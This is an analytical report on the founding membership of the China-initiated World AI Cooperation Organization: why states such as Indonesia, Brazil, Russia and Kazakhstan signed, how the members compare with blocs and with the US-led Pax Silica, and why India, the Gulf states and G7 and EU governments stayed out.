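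Membership therefore added little to what China was already offering everyone. It gave a state a part in shaping the new organisation, founder status and some goodwill from China, which might help when China allocates the training places.

The deadline for founding membership largely explains the rush of signatures at the end of July. Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, told reporters on 17 July that countries could register as founding members until 30 July, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia joins WAICO as founding member to boost AI development* (2026). Seven states signed on 31 July, so either China allowed an extra day or the date ANTARA reported was slightly wrong.

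### Stated and inferred motives

| Motive | Governments whose officials gave it | States for which it is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, training and investment | Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia | Lesotho, Pakistan |
| A voice in international rules | Brazil, Cameroon, Indonesia, Russia | Kazakhstan |
| Closer ties with Beijing | Indonesia | Brazil, Kazakhstan, Lesotho, Pakistan, Serbia |
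| Foreign markets for their own AI | Russia | – |
| A technology forum outside Western control | Russia, in part | Belarus, Cuba, Iran |

### Technology and training

Indonesia gave one of the fullest explanations. Hartarto, who signed for the country, said the benefit of joining was "to ensure Indonesia does not fall behind in AI development". Before leaving Jakarta, he said Indonesia should be a principal actor in the global digital economy "instead of a mere market", according to ANTARA's *RI to participate in China's initiative AI cooperation, WAICO*.

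He wanted investment commitments and technology transfer in AI, telecommunications and robotics. During his visit from 16 to 19 July, he was due to meet ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the robot makers Unitree and Deep Robotics, and the telecoms supplier FiberHome. China invested $7.5 billion in Indonesia in 2025, or $10.6 billion including money from Hong Kong. Indonesia also hoped its digital economy would grow. RRI's *Indonesia Joins WAICO as Founder to Shape Global AI Governance* (2026) put its size at about $130 billion, with a projected rise to $366 billion by 2030.

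The signing gave Hartarto a good occasion for these meetings, though none of them required Indonesia to join WAICO. He described the decision to join as a follow-up to a digital economy agreement he had signed with China's trade minister in 2022. Indonesia's interest in technology largely overlapped with its interest in ties with Beijing.

Indonesia was still writing its own AI rules. Two presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and the other on a national roadmap for 2026 to 2029, were awaiting approval. Angga Raka Prabowo, the deputy minister for communication and digital affairs, said that WAICO would help align Indonesia's AI governance with international practice. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *Indonesia Joins China-Initiated AI Body as Its Own Rulebook Takes Shape* pointed out that membership does not immediately change what companies in Indonesia have to do.

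Hartarto also said that WAICO was established within the UN framework, which is misleading because WAICO endorses the UN Charter but is not a UN body. The description may have made membership easier to defend in a country with a long tradition of non-alignment.

Ethiopia's reasons were more general. Belete Molla, the minister of innovation and technology, signed the agreement. His ministry said that membership reflected Ethiopia's growing commitment to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). In Addis Fortune's *Ethiopia Joins Global AI Cooperation Body as Founding Member* (2026), Belete cited the country's national AI institute and AI policy. Both statements presented membership as recognition of what Ethiopia had already done, and neither named a project that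 Ethiopia hoped to get from WAICO.

Cameroon's needs match the Chinese offer more closely. Minette Libom Li Likeng, the minister of posts and telecommunications, signed for the country. According to ART's *Cameroon Joins the Founding States of WAICO* (2026), a statement from the national telecoms regulator, Cameroon is still working on a legal framework for AI, training modules and dedicated infrastructure. The regulator presented membership as a step in carrying out the national AI strategy and as a way to align with international standards. It also noted that China's 2025 action plan covered data centres and other digital infrastructure. WAICO itself has not promised to build any of this infrastructure.

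It is harder to tell what Lesotho's government expected, because the news came through the Chinese embassy. Lesotho Tribune itself expected membership to open channels for technical cooperation, skills development and a role in international AI policy, but it knew of no planned project involving the country.

### A voice in the rules

Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister of management and innovation in public services, represented the country at the signing, according to a photo caption in Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). Her ministry is responsible for digital government, so her presence suggests that Brazil was thinking partly about AI in its own administration.

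Brazil's government expected practical benefits from WAICO, much like those Indonesia expected. TeleSíntese's *Brasil participa da fundação de organização internacional WAICO* (2026) lists benefits that largely follow the priorities Chinese officials had set for WAICO, plus the coordination of national strategies. The foreign ministry stressed that the technology should be safe, ethical and centred on people (Farinelli, *Brasil adere iniciativa da China para regulação da Inteligência Artificial*, 2026). The government also linked its signature to a wider effort to increase Brazil's role in multilateral technology cooperation.

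*Brasil deve aproveitar aliança com China para soberania digital em IA* (Pordeus León, 2026) reports that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had already called for intergovernmental governance of AI in which every state has a seat. He argued that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries or a tool of manipulation for billionaires. WAICO only partly meets this demand, since most governments have not joined.

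Brazil's government has also said that the country cannot depend on any one model, Chinese or Western, and talks to every initiative that might increase its digital sovereignty. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, called the signature a hedge in the split between the United States and China. This is an outsider's reading, but it is close to the government's own statement.

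The Brazilian experts whom Pordeus León interviewed supported closer cooperation with China but doubted that it would be enough. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira, a sociologist at the Federal University of ABC, said that if he received 10 million reais for AI projects, he would have to spend 5 million on cloud storage from companies such as Amazon or Huawei. He argued that Brazil could not absorb what it learned from China without its own infrastructure and control over its data. Ettore Arpini, who founded an organisation that supports the training of AI professionals, saw Brazil's ability to move between Chinese and Western initiatives as an advantage. He also warned against treating AI as the business of a single sector.

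Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejects digital sovereignty as a goal. In an article that Pordeus León summarised, Helberg predicted that countries building their own computers, data and models would end up in "synchronised mediocrity", each rebuilding last year's technology while American companies developed new technology. He argued that these countries would gain more by using the infrastructure that large technology companies had already built.

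Helberg's argument is somewhat convincing for small states such as Lesotho, which has little prospect of training an advanced model alone. It is less convincing as an argument against WAICO, because members do not have to build everything themselves, and buying American services would not give them a say in the rules. Helberg also represents a government that wants other countries to choose American suppliers.

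Indonesia's officials also wanted influence over the rules. Hartarto said that Indonesia had to be "directly involved" in global AI governance, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia joins China-initiated global AI cooperation body* (2026). He saw founding membership as an opportunity to shape WAICO, and wanted AI that was "not monopolized by any single power". He did not name a country, and the phrase could apply to the United States, but also to China if it became WAICO's dominant supplier.

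Kazakhstan sent Zhaslan Madiyev, its deputy prime minister and minister for AI. The next day, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution shaping the future of AI, according to Xinhua. If he expected that, it made sense to join before the Council had settled its working methods. But he was a guest at China's conference, so praise was to be expected.

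Schaefer described China as betting that a Shanghai-based body would attract developing countries that cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules made elsewhere. The point about rules fits what Brazil and Indonesia said, while the one about prices is her own plausible inference. She also saw WAICO as a way to move the Global South onto Chinese AI technology. That would create a tension for members that want both technology and influence, because relying on Chinese systems would make it harder for them to oppose China in the Council.

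Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, similarly argued that China's offer to protect countries against exclusion from the AI economy would appeal to states without leading AI companies, which is most of the world. She also doubted that China would put its promises of equality above its political preferences. The offer's appeal helps explain the membership, but not why Kenya joined and Nigeria did not.

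### Ties with Beijing

Brazil was getting Chinese AI technology before WAICO existed. In April 2026 its science ministry and Serpro, the federal data-processing service, signed a cooperation agreement with the Chinese company iFlytek, according to Forum Macao's *Brazil and China Strengthen AI Co-operation to Support State Capacity* (2026). The science minister wanted joint development and the transfer of knowledge to Brazil.

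In August, after the signing, Lula announced a larger project, a partnership with Huawei and iFlytek to expand Brazil's supercomputing capacity and develop AI models in Portuguese, as reported in Forum Macao's *Brazil announces partnership with Chinese companies to develop artificial intelligence* (2026). The national education and research network will run the project, and the hardware will be in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The expansion could ease the shortage Amadeu described, but it would also make Brazil more dependent on Huawei.

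Neither deal seems to have come from WAICO. Forum Macao had already linked Brazil's signature to closer talks with China on cloud computing, semiconductors and critical minerals. Joining WAICO was one more step in Brazil's relationship with China, and refusing a founding role might have made the other talks more awkward.

Pakistan's and Serbia's wider relations with China suggest why they signed. Mohammad Ishaq Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister and deputy prime minister, signed for his country. China is Pakistan's main arms supplier and has financed many of its power stations and roads. This relationship and Pakistan's ambitious training target gave it strong reasons to join. Serbia has had a free-trade agreement with China since July 2024, and Chinese companies own its largest steelworks and its main copper mine. Supporting a Chinese diplomatic project was an easy way for Serbia to protect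 these interests while it continued its application to join the EU.

Other governments have described WAICO in terms of what China wants from it. Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, in *Beijing Offers Countries of the Global South an Alternative* (2026), called it a new tool for coordination and saw the Shanghai meetings as an attempt to unite the Global South around China's vision of AI governance. Ukraine has an interest in warning against a body that Russia helped to found. It may well be right about China's aim, but that aim does not explain why Brazil or Ethiopia signed.

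### A forum outside Western control

Russia's reasons differ most from the others'. Deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko said that Russia was one of the few countries with its own large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He expected membership to help Russia share its experience, learn from others and promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to *Россия вошла в число учредителей Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026), a report by the Russian business news agency PRIME. Russia therefore joined partly to sell its products, which could make it compete with China for the same customers.

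Grigorenko also called for transparent rules for "extraterritorial technologies". He probably meant services, most of them American, that companies run from one country and people use in another. The issue was in the news in Moscow that day. The government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta covered the signing in *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации* (Козлов, 2026). The same afternoon, it also reported that the Russian messenger MAX had disappeared from Google's app store, and that critics in the lower house of parliament saw the removal of services owned by VK, a Russian internet company, as sanctions pressure.

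Both Russian reports name the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, as the signer, and PRIME's information came from Grigorenko's office. These reports are stronger evidence than the Chinese notice naming Maxim Oreshkin, because the Russian government decided who would sign for it. Oreshkin may have led the delegation.

Judging by their situation, Belarus, Cuba and Iran have similar reasons to want a forum that Western governments do not control. All three are under US sanctions, and OpenAI has long left them and Russia off its list of supported countries. In WAICO they can discuss technical standards and look for suppliers without Western governments present.

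WAICO cannot lift sanctions, however, and Chinese companies with business in the United States may still hesitate to supply sanctioned countries. Russia, Belarus and Iran already meet China in the SCO, so the new forum is probably worth most to Cuba, which is not a member. Sanctions also cannot explain why states such as Brazil, Kenya and Indonesia joined.

### How much commitment does a signature show?

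If joining requires almost nothing of a state, a long list of founding members is a poor measure of how much they care. The available evidence mostly supports this view, but not equally for every state.

The rank of the signers is the strongest evidence of their states' commitment. Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia and Russia also sent ministers to the July ceremony, which, with the states listed earlier, makes at least eight besides China. Six of these eight ministers were responsible for the economy, technology or public services rather than foreign affairs, which suggests that their governments saw WAICO as a practical programme as well as a diplomatic gesture.

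But a senior visitor is weak evidence of a government's intentions. A minister's trip is not expensive, and a major AI conference was opening in the same city the next day. The signers for most of the other states are unknown and may have been more junior. Thailand's prime minister attended the conference and praised WAICO, yet Thailand did not sign.

There is even less evidence of funding. None of the governments quoted here announced a contribution to WAICO, and Entrepreneur Asia Pacific noted that the founding announcement did not explain how the organisation would pay for its work. China made the only large promises, and Xi did not say that WAICO would manage the training or the regional centres. Brazil's project with Huawei and iFlytek shows that it is willing to invest in AI with Chinese partners, but the project is separate from WAICO.

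Russia has done the most to follow up its signature. Казаков (2026), in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. China's legislature had approved ratification 12 days earlier. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification, so at least two founding members, China and Russia, have approved the agreement. The decree instructs Russia's foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the depositary.

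Russia accepted the agreement quickly, but it probably took on few obligations. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty that transfers state powers to an international organisation or makes the organisation's decisions legally binding on Russia. Mishustin's government accepted the agreement by decree, so it presumably believes that the agreement does neither.

Other governments have shown less urgency. Brazil said on the day of the signing that membership would follow its domestic procedures, including possible ratification. Indonesia's immediate task was to finish its national AI regulations, which it had been developing since 2025.

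The best argument that the signatures mean something is how few states signed. The Shanghai conference drew representatives of more than 100 countries and international organisations, according to the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, but only 38 states had signed by November. If membership brought goodwill from China without drawbacks, many more developing countries would probably have joined. Some that stayed out probably feared a reaction from Washington, while others may have seen no benefit or not been ready to decide in July.

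Signing carried a political risk for some members, even though it created few legal duties. Brazil signed while Republicans in Washington were pressing President Trump to act against a Brazilian bill to regulate large technology companies, as the news site Opera Mundi reported that month. Russia and Cuba were already under US sanctions and had much less to lose. Brazil's signature is therefore better evidence of a deliberate choice than theirs, even though Russia approved the agreement much faster.

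## Do the signatories form a political bloc?

The signatories form only a loose political bloc. About two-thirds of them belong to neither the SCO nor BRICS, and at least five take part in AI arrangements with Western governments. But almost every SCO member and most BRICS members signed the agreement, so describing WAICO as a club of China's friends is partly accurate.

These counts cover the 37 states that had signed by 31 July 2026. *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 38 members on 19 August, so an unnamed 38th state had probably signed by then. Including it would raise any count by at most one.

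### How the list compares with existing groups

Xi promised in July to set up AI centres with six regional groups. The table shows how many members of each group signed.

| Group | Members | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCO | 10 | 9 | India |
| BRICS | 10 | 7 | Egypt, India, United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| ASEAN | 11 | 7 | Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste |
| African Union | 55 | 13 | 42 members, including Egypt and Nigeria |
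| CELAC (Latin America and the Caribbean) | 33 | 5 | 28 members, including Argentina, Chile and Mexico |
| Arab League | 22 | 3 | 19 members, including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the UAE |

The BRICS row leaves out Saudi Arabia, whose status is unclear. In 2023, BRICS leaders invited it to join from January 2024. A report from Fudan University counts it as a full member from that date, but the Saudi government has avoided confirming that it accepted. If Saudi Arabia is a member, seven of 11 BRICS states signed.

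The share of signatories is highest in the two groups that include China. It is lower in ASEAN, whose members are China's neighbours, and a quarter or less in Africa, Latin America and the Arab world. Closeness to China therefore predicts membership much better than being a developing country does. Still, 18 of the 37 signatories are outside ASEAN and the two groups that include China. Eleven of them are African, and the others are Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela, Oman, Serbia and Georgia.

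The SCO comes closest to having joined as a group. At their summit in Tianjin on 1 September 2025, SCO leaders issued a declaration on AI, reproduced in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. They agreed to coordinate their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, the same three subjects Xi named when he presented his plan for WAICO two months later. All nine states listed in the declaration signed the WAICO agreement the following July. India, the only other SCO member, is not listed in the declaration and did not sign the agreement.

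### Who belongs to Pax Silica

If WAICO were one of two opposing blocs, most of the states that stayed out should have joined the American alternative. Most have not.

Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, had 25 partners by August 2026, according to *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington think tank ITIF. The partners are 24 states and the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June.

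| Joined | Partners |
|---|---|
| December 2025, at the launch | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| Between the launch and the second summit | Finland, India (February), Norway, Philippines (April), Qatar, Sweden, UAE |
| June 2026, at the second summit | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama |
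| July 2026 | Italy |

Kazakhstan is the only state in both organisations, so together they include 60 states, leaving 133 of the UN's 193 members in neither. The EU's signature arguably covers its other member states too, but counting them all would still leave 112 outside, including Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Thailand.

Pax Silica extends beyond the West to India, the Philippines, two Gulf monarchies and five Latin American countries. But it has no African partner, probably because the United States has looked for countries that can contribute chips, minerals, ports or money to the AI supply chain. Some African countries have important minerals, so they may join later. There is no sign so far that Lesotho or Togo turned down an American offer when they joined WAICO.

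The two bodies also do different things, so a government could reasonably want to join both. Pax Silica's declaration sets shared expectations on supply chains, investment screening and the protection of sensitive technology, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). It does not promise training for officials or a seat on a council that discusses global AI rules.

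### India

India is the most important absentee. It belongs to both the SCO and BRICS and presents itself as a voice of the Global South, so WAICO's aims should suit it. Its government does not seem to have publicly explained why it stayed out. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* discusses the decision at length and mentions continuing tensions between India and China, but quotes no official reason.

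Those tensions are the most likely explanation. Soldiers from the two countries fought a deadly clash on their Himalayan border in June 2020, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps on security grounds. Relations had improved by 2025, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi travelled to Tianjin for the SCO summit. India endorsed the summit's main declaration, which included general language on the equal right of all countries to develop AI, but it is not among the nine states in the separate AI declaration. It is unclear which part of that text India disliked, but India was already keeping its distance from China's AI diplomacy before WAICO was founded.

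India belongs to at least one institution that China leads, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, where it is the second-largest shareholder and one of the biggest borrowers. The bank gives India loans and a known share of the votes, whereas WAICO has offered no comparable funding and its voting rules are not public. AI is also more sensitive than roads or power lines, because it involves data, public services and military uses.

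India also had other partners and other places to discuss AI rules. It signed the Pax Silica declaration in February 2026, five months before the Shanghai ceremony. Asia Society (2026) lists what India brought to that initiative, including chip designers, capacity for processing critical minerals, and political weight as a member of the Quad with the United States, Japan and Australia. That February, India hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi, where ministers from the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) also met. India helped found GPAI in 2020.

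Indian officials have also worried about their country's dependence on American AI. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) reports that in June, after restrictions affecting the American AI company Anthropic, Indian officials said the US government had promised that India's access to AI would continue. Needing that promise gave India some reason not to annoy the United States a few weeks later. The episode could also have given India a reason to find a second supplier, but India evidently did not want that supplier to be China.

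India has since moved closer to the US-led group. In November it also signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and eight other countries. They agreed to treat protecting AI supply chains as a shared task, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). Free Press Journal's *India Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative, Signs San Francisco Declaration* also lists closer cooperation on semiconductors among the declaration's aims. Ten signatories is fewer than half the number of partners Pax Silica had in August, so India was among the more committed ones.

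*The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian news magazine The Week, warned that staying out of WAICO could leave India isolated. India was preparing to host the 2026 BRICS summit, and most other BRICS members had just joined WAICO. The risk seems small for now, because WAICO has not adopted any rules and India could still join if the organisation became important.

### The Gulf states, Singapore and other absentees

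Of the five Gulf Arab monarchies that stayed out of WAICO, the UAE and Qatar had joined Pax Silica. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that both, along with Bahrain, also signed the AI Opportunity Partnership statement, a separate US-sponsored text from the June summit. Bahrain had not yet become a Pax Silica partner. Saudi Arabia was not in Pax Silica either, but it joined GPAI in February, as GPAI (2026) announced after its New Delhi meeting. Kuwait belongs to neither Pax Silica nor GPAI.

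None of the five seems to have given a public reason for staying out of WAICO. The UAE's reason is the easiest to guess. It wants to be a world centre for AI and needs American chips to become one. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026), the country's delegation to the June summit included the AI company G42 and the investment firm MGX. G42 had already agreed to phase out Chinese hardware before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Joining a Chinese AI organisation could have reopened the argument over the UAE's links to China that this concession had settled. The same may be true of Saudi Arabia, which also wants large numbers of American chips, but there is less evidence for it.

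Singapore was one of the first seven signatories of Pax Silica and a founding member of GPAI. It has not explained its absence from WAICO either. Singapore usually tries to avoid choosing between China and the United States, and may be waiting to see what WAICO does.

The Philippines has a more obvious quarrel with China, over territory in the South China Sea. It joined Pax Silica in April, with plans for a 4,000-acre industrial zone on the island of Luzon. But Vietnam has a similar dispute with China and signed the WAICO agreement, so territorial disputes alone do not explain which states signed. Thailand and Timor-Leste have joined neither body, and neither was among the 24 Pax Silica partners Starr listed in July.

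Neither Egypt nor Nigeria is known to have publicly explained its absence. Their absence is only weak evidence that they prefer the United States, since they have not joined Pax Silica either.

### Members with ties to Western governments

Five signatories also take part in AI arrangements that Western governments lead or helped to set up.

| WAICO signatory | AI arrangements with Western governments | EU candidate |
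|---|---|---|
| Brazil | GPAI | – |
| Georgia | Council of Europe's AI convention (signed 2024) | Since 2023 |
| Kazakhstan | Pax Silica; AI Opportunity Partnership statement | – |
| Senegal | GPAI | – |
| Serbia | GPAI | Since 2012 |

Brazil, Senegal and Serbia are the only WAICO signatories on the list of 46 GPAI member countries in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Joining GPAI now takes more effort than signing the WAICO agreement. A country must commit to the OECD's AI principles, show that it promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. It also pays €20,000 a year, and all existing members must agree to admit it. Serbia has been especially active in GPAI and hosted its ministers in Belgrade in December 2024. It remained a member after signing the WAICO agreement in Shanghai.

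Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Signing the convention, like signing the WAICO agreement, commits Georgia to little on its own.

Serbia and Georgia are both candidates for EU membership, but Georgia's candidacy means much less. Serbia has been negotiating with the EU since 2014. In Georgia's case, EU leaders concluded in June 2024 that the government's actions had in effect halted the accession process, and that November the government announced that it would not pursue accession talks until the end of 2028. Georgia has also had a strategic partnership with China since 2023. It made its European commitments on AI before the worst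 of its dispute with the EU, so its WAICO membership fits a turn away from the EU at least as well as an attempt to balance between the EU and China.

Other WAICO members may also have signed the AI Opportunity Partnership statement. Tanner and colleagues reported that the United States and 34 others signed it in June, but the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, does not list the signatories. Kazakhstan certainly signed, because its government announced it in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). No other WAICO member has confirmed signing.

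The signatories endorsed light regulation, private investment and wider access to computing power, and agreed to explore exporting their AI technology together. They did not promise to stay out of other organisations, so a WAICO member could have signed the statement without breaking its terms. However, joint exports would be awkward for a WAICO member because the Shanghai body also plans to match countries with suppliers.

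Some signatories have close ties to the United States outside AI. US law classes Brazil, Kenya and Pakistan as major non-NATO allies, which gives them advantages in defence trade but no promise of protection. Six signatories (Cambodia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Uzbekistan and Vietnam) attended the first meeting of President Trump's Board of Peace in Washington in February 2026 as members, according to a list from India's Ministry of External Affairs. Brazil and Kenya were among the five partner countries that France involved in the G7 summit in June, a month before they signed in Shanghai. These ties are weak evidence of the states' AI policies, but they make it hard to describe all 37 signatories as part of a Chinese camp.

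### Kazakhstan's two signatures

Kazakhstan is the clearest case of a country working with both sides. Madiyev, its AI minister, signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June, three weeks before he signed in Shanghai.

RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from a London think tank, explains the choice mainly by the technology Kazakhstan needs. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia chips, and the first was delayed while the country waited for an American export licence. Its two main Kazakh-language models build on models that Meta published. The American company Firebird has agreed to help develop a data centre complex at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city, with a planned investment of $10 billion and, according to the minister, 100,000 AI chips. China supplies other parts of Kazakhstan's AI system and is one of its main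 trading partners.

Kazakhstan also has uranium to offer in return. It produced about 40 per cent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 per cent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactor operators, according to The Times of Central Asia. This gives it more room to resist pressure than a country that only buys technology has. The double membership also fits its long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy of seeking useful relations with competing powers without depending on any one of them.

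The US government may not accept this for long. In August, a Reuters story republished by The Jerusalem Post described a draft letter from the State Department to the signatories of the AI Opportunity Partnership statement. The draft warned that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not mention China, but a US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether the wording might change.

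Whether the two memberships conflict depends on what WAICO asks of its members. Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement describes civilian cooperation and common approaches to standards and safety, but mentions no commitment to share data, give access to computing power, buy particular products or transfer controlled technology. If that summary is complete, the memberships do not yet directly conflict. They could if a WAICO project placed Chinese equipment in a data centre that also housed restricted American chips.

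Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge of Pax Silica, distinguished minerals from chip manufacturing in January when asked about countries with close ties to China, saying that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity." He spoke before WAICO existed, but the distinction would give the United States a reason to keep buying Kazakh uranium and metals even if it limited cooperation on advanced computing.

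*Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) reports that Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, thinks his country is unlikely to abandon AI cooperation with China. He expects much to depend on how far the United States goes. On 22 October, two months after the draft letter became public, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as a member of both bodies.

### Hedging or alignment?

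A state hedges when it keeps useful ties with rival powers in case relations with one of them go wrong, and aligns when it takes one side and accepts worse relations with the other. IANS's *Pax Silica and WAICO may herald new era of bloc politics* (2026) warned of two parallel digital worlds, one centred on Washington and the other on Beijing. Kemelova (2026), in *Experts*, suggested instead that AI may make exclusive alliances harder to sustain, and treated Kazakhstan as the test case.

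Alignment describes Russia, Belarus, Iran and Cuba fairly well, since US sanctions leave them few ways to balance between the two powers.

Hedging better describes Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia, which have kept working with Western partners, and probably Indonesia too. *Indonesia’s AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) reports analysts' warnings that membership could limit Indonesia's access to American models. Hartarto, who signed for Indonesia, called WAICO "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica. His statement is consistent with hedging, though a government moving quietly towards China might say the same. Better evidence would be whether Indonesia keeps buying American chips and cloud services.

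American policy may also be encouraging countries to hedge. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, noted growing calls for AI sovereignty and said he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. If governments fear that the United States might cut off their access to AI, even friendly ones have reason to want a second supplier. An ultimatum over WAICO could strengthen that fear.

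Neither word fits many of the smaller members. Hedging requires a relationship with the other side worth protecting, and there is little sign that Lesotho, Zambia or Dominica had much of one in AI. Their signatures are weak evidence of which side they would choose if they had to.

WAICO has a core of states close to China, a number of members that deal with both China and the United States, and many whose position is unknown. If the United States forced governments with ties to both sides to choose one, the membership could become more like a bloc, but it could also shrink. So far only Kazakhstan is known to face that choice directly, and it has more to bargain with than most members.

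## Why did no G7 or EU member sign?

The United States and the EU stayed out for different reasons. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI and sees China as its main rival in the technology. The EU supports global governance, but it wants rules tied to human rights and is trying to depend less on Chinese suppliers. Both already discuss AI with their allies elsewhere, and neither needed the training and technology that drew developing countries to WAICO. Much of this is inference from these governments' general statements about AI, because few known statements deal with WAICO itself.

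### Invitations and contacts

When China proposed the organisation in July 2025, it welcomed "all countries that are sincere and willing" to join the preparatory work, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). A year later, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the closing text of the Shanghai conference, still described WAICO as open to all countries.

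Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, presented the proposal in July 2025 to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Germany, Russia, South Africa, Qatar and South Korea, according to *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation*. Russia and South Africa signed the agreement a year later. Germany, Qatar and South Korea did not, and all three have joined the US-led Pax Silica.

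Anne Bouverot, the French president's special envoy for AI, said at the same conference that AI must not worsen existing inequalities and should "uplift all countries", according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025). This is close to WAICO's stated purpose, so France probably did not disagree with its aims. It is not publicly known whether any G7 or EU government saw a draft of the agreement or commented on one.

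China reportedly made a more direct approach in October 2026, inviting the European Commission, the EU's executive, to join. The Commission told member states' experts about the offer that week, according to *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ* (2026) on the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az. The article summarises a report by the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, which relied on unnamed sources. The Commission does not seem to have replied publicly.

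Membership is reportedly open to states, so the EU itself might be limited to observer status unless the members change the agreement. EU countries may not be free to sign alone either. Under EU law, a member state cannot conclude a treaty by itself if the treaty might affect common EU rules, and the EU has had common rules on AI since it adopted its AI Act in 2024. When the Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature that year, the Commission signed for the EU as a whole. The restriction would matter little if WAICO only ran training courses, but it would matter more if WAICO tried to harmonise technical standards.

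The guests named in the chair's July 2026 statement include no G7 or EU leaders. Some G7 and EU governments probably sent diplomats, but the statement does not list them. The Next Web noted that few major American technology companies took part.

Europeans did go to Shanghai to discuss AI rules, but without committing the EU to anything. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chairs the committee that writes European AI standards, gave a keynote at a standards forum during the conference, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), the standards bodies to which his committee belongs. A delegation from the European Parliament's foreign affairs committee was due in the city just afterwards to talk to Chinese technology companies, according to *EU soll nicht im Namen von Regeln neue Mauern errichten* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese state news site.

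The closest thing to an American position on WAICO is the State Department's draft letter against joining rival initiatives. Stanciuc quotes the line "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" from it. The draft became public only in August, so it cannot explain why governments did not sign in July, though it may affect what they do next.

The positions of the other six G7 countries are harder to establish, and most of the evidence is indirect. Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and Italy belong to Pax Silica, and France is tied to it through the EU. Canada was in neither Pax Silica nor WAICO in August, so loyalty to the American initiative cannot explain why it stayed out of the Chinese one.

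### Washington and Brussels disagree about rules

The Trump administration stated its objection to bodies like WAICO five months before the Shanghai ceremony. In February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation to the New Delhi summit and said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

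He argued that governance had to be local because centralised control slows the adoption of AI, and because a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He also told other governments that looking after their own people did not mean joining international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

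WAICO probably could not have satisfied him. He could call it symbolic if its Council can only make recommendations, and a Council that can bind members would take away some of their self-determination.

Kratsios also offered developing countries an alternative to much of what WAICO promises. He announced new AI financing from several US agencies, a scheme to include partner countries' own companies in American AI exports, and a Tech Prosperity Corps of volunteers to help public services use AI. The United States was never likely to join WAICO to receive help, and it already had its own programme for providing it.

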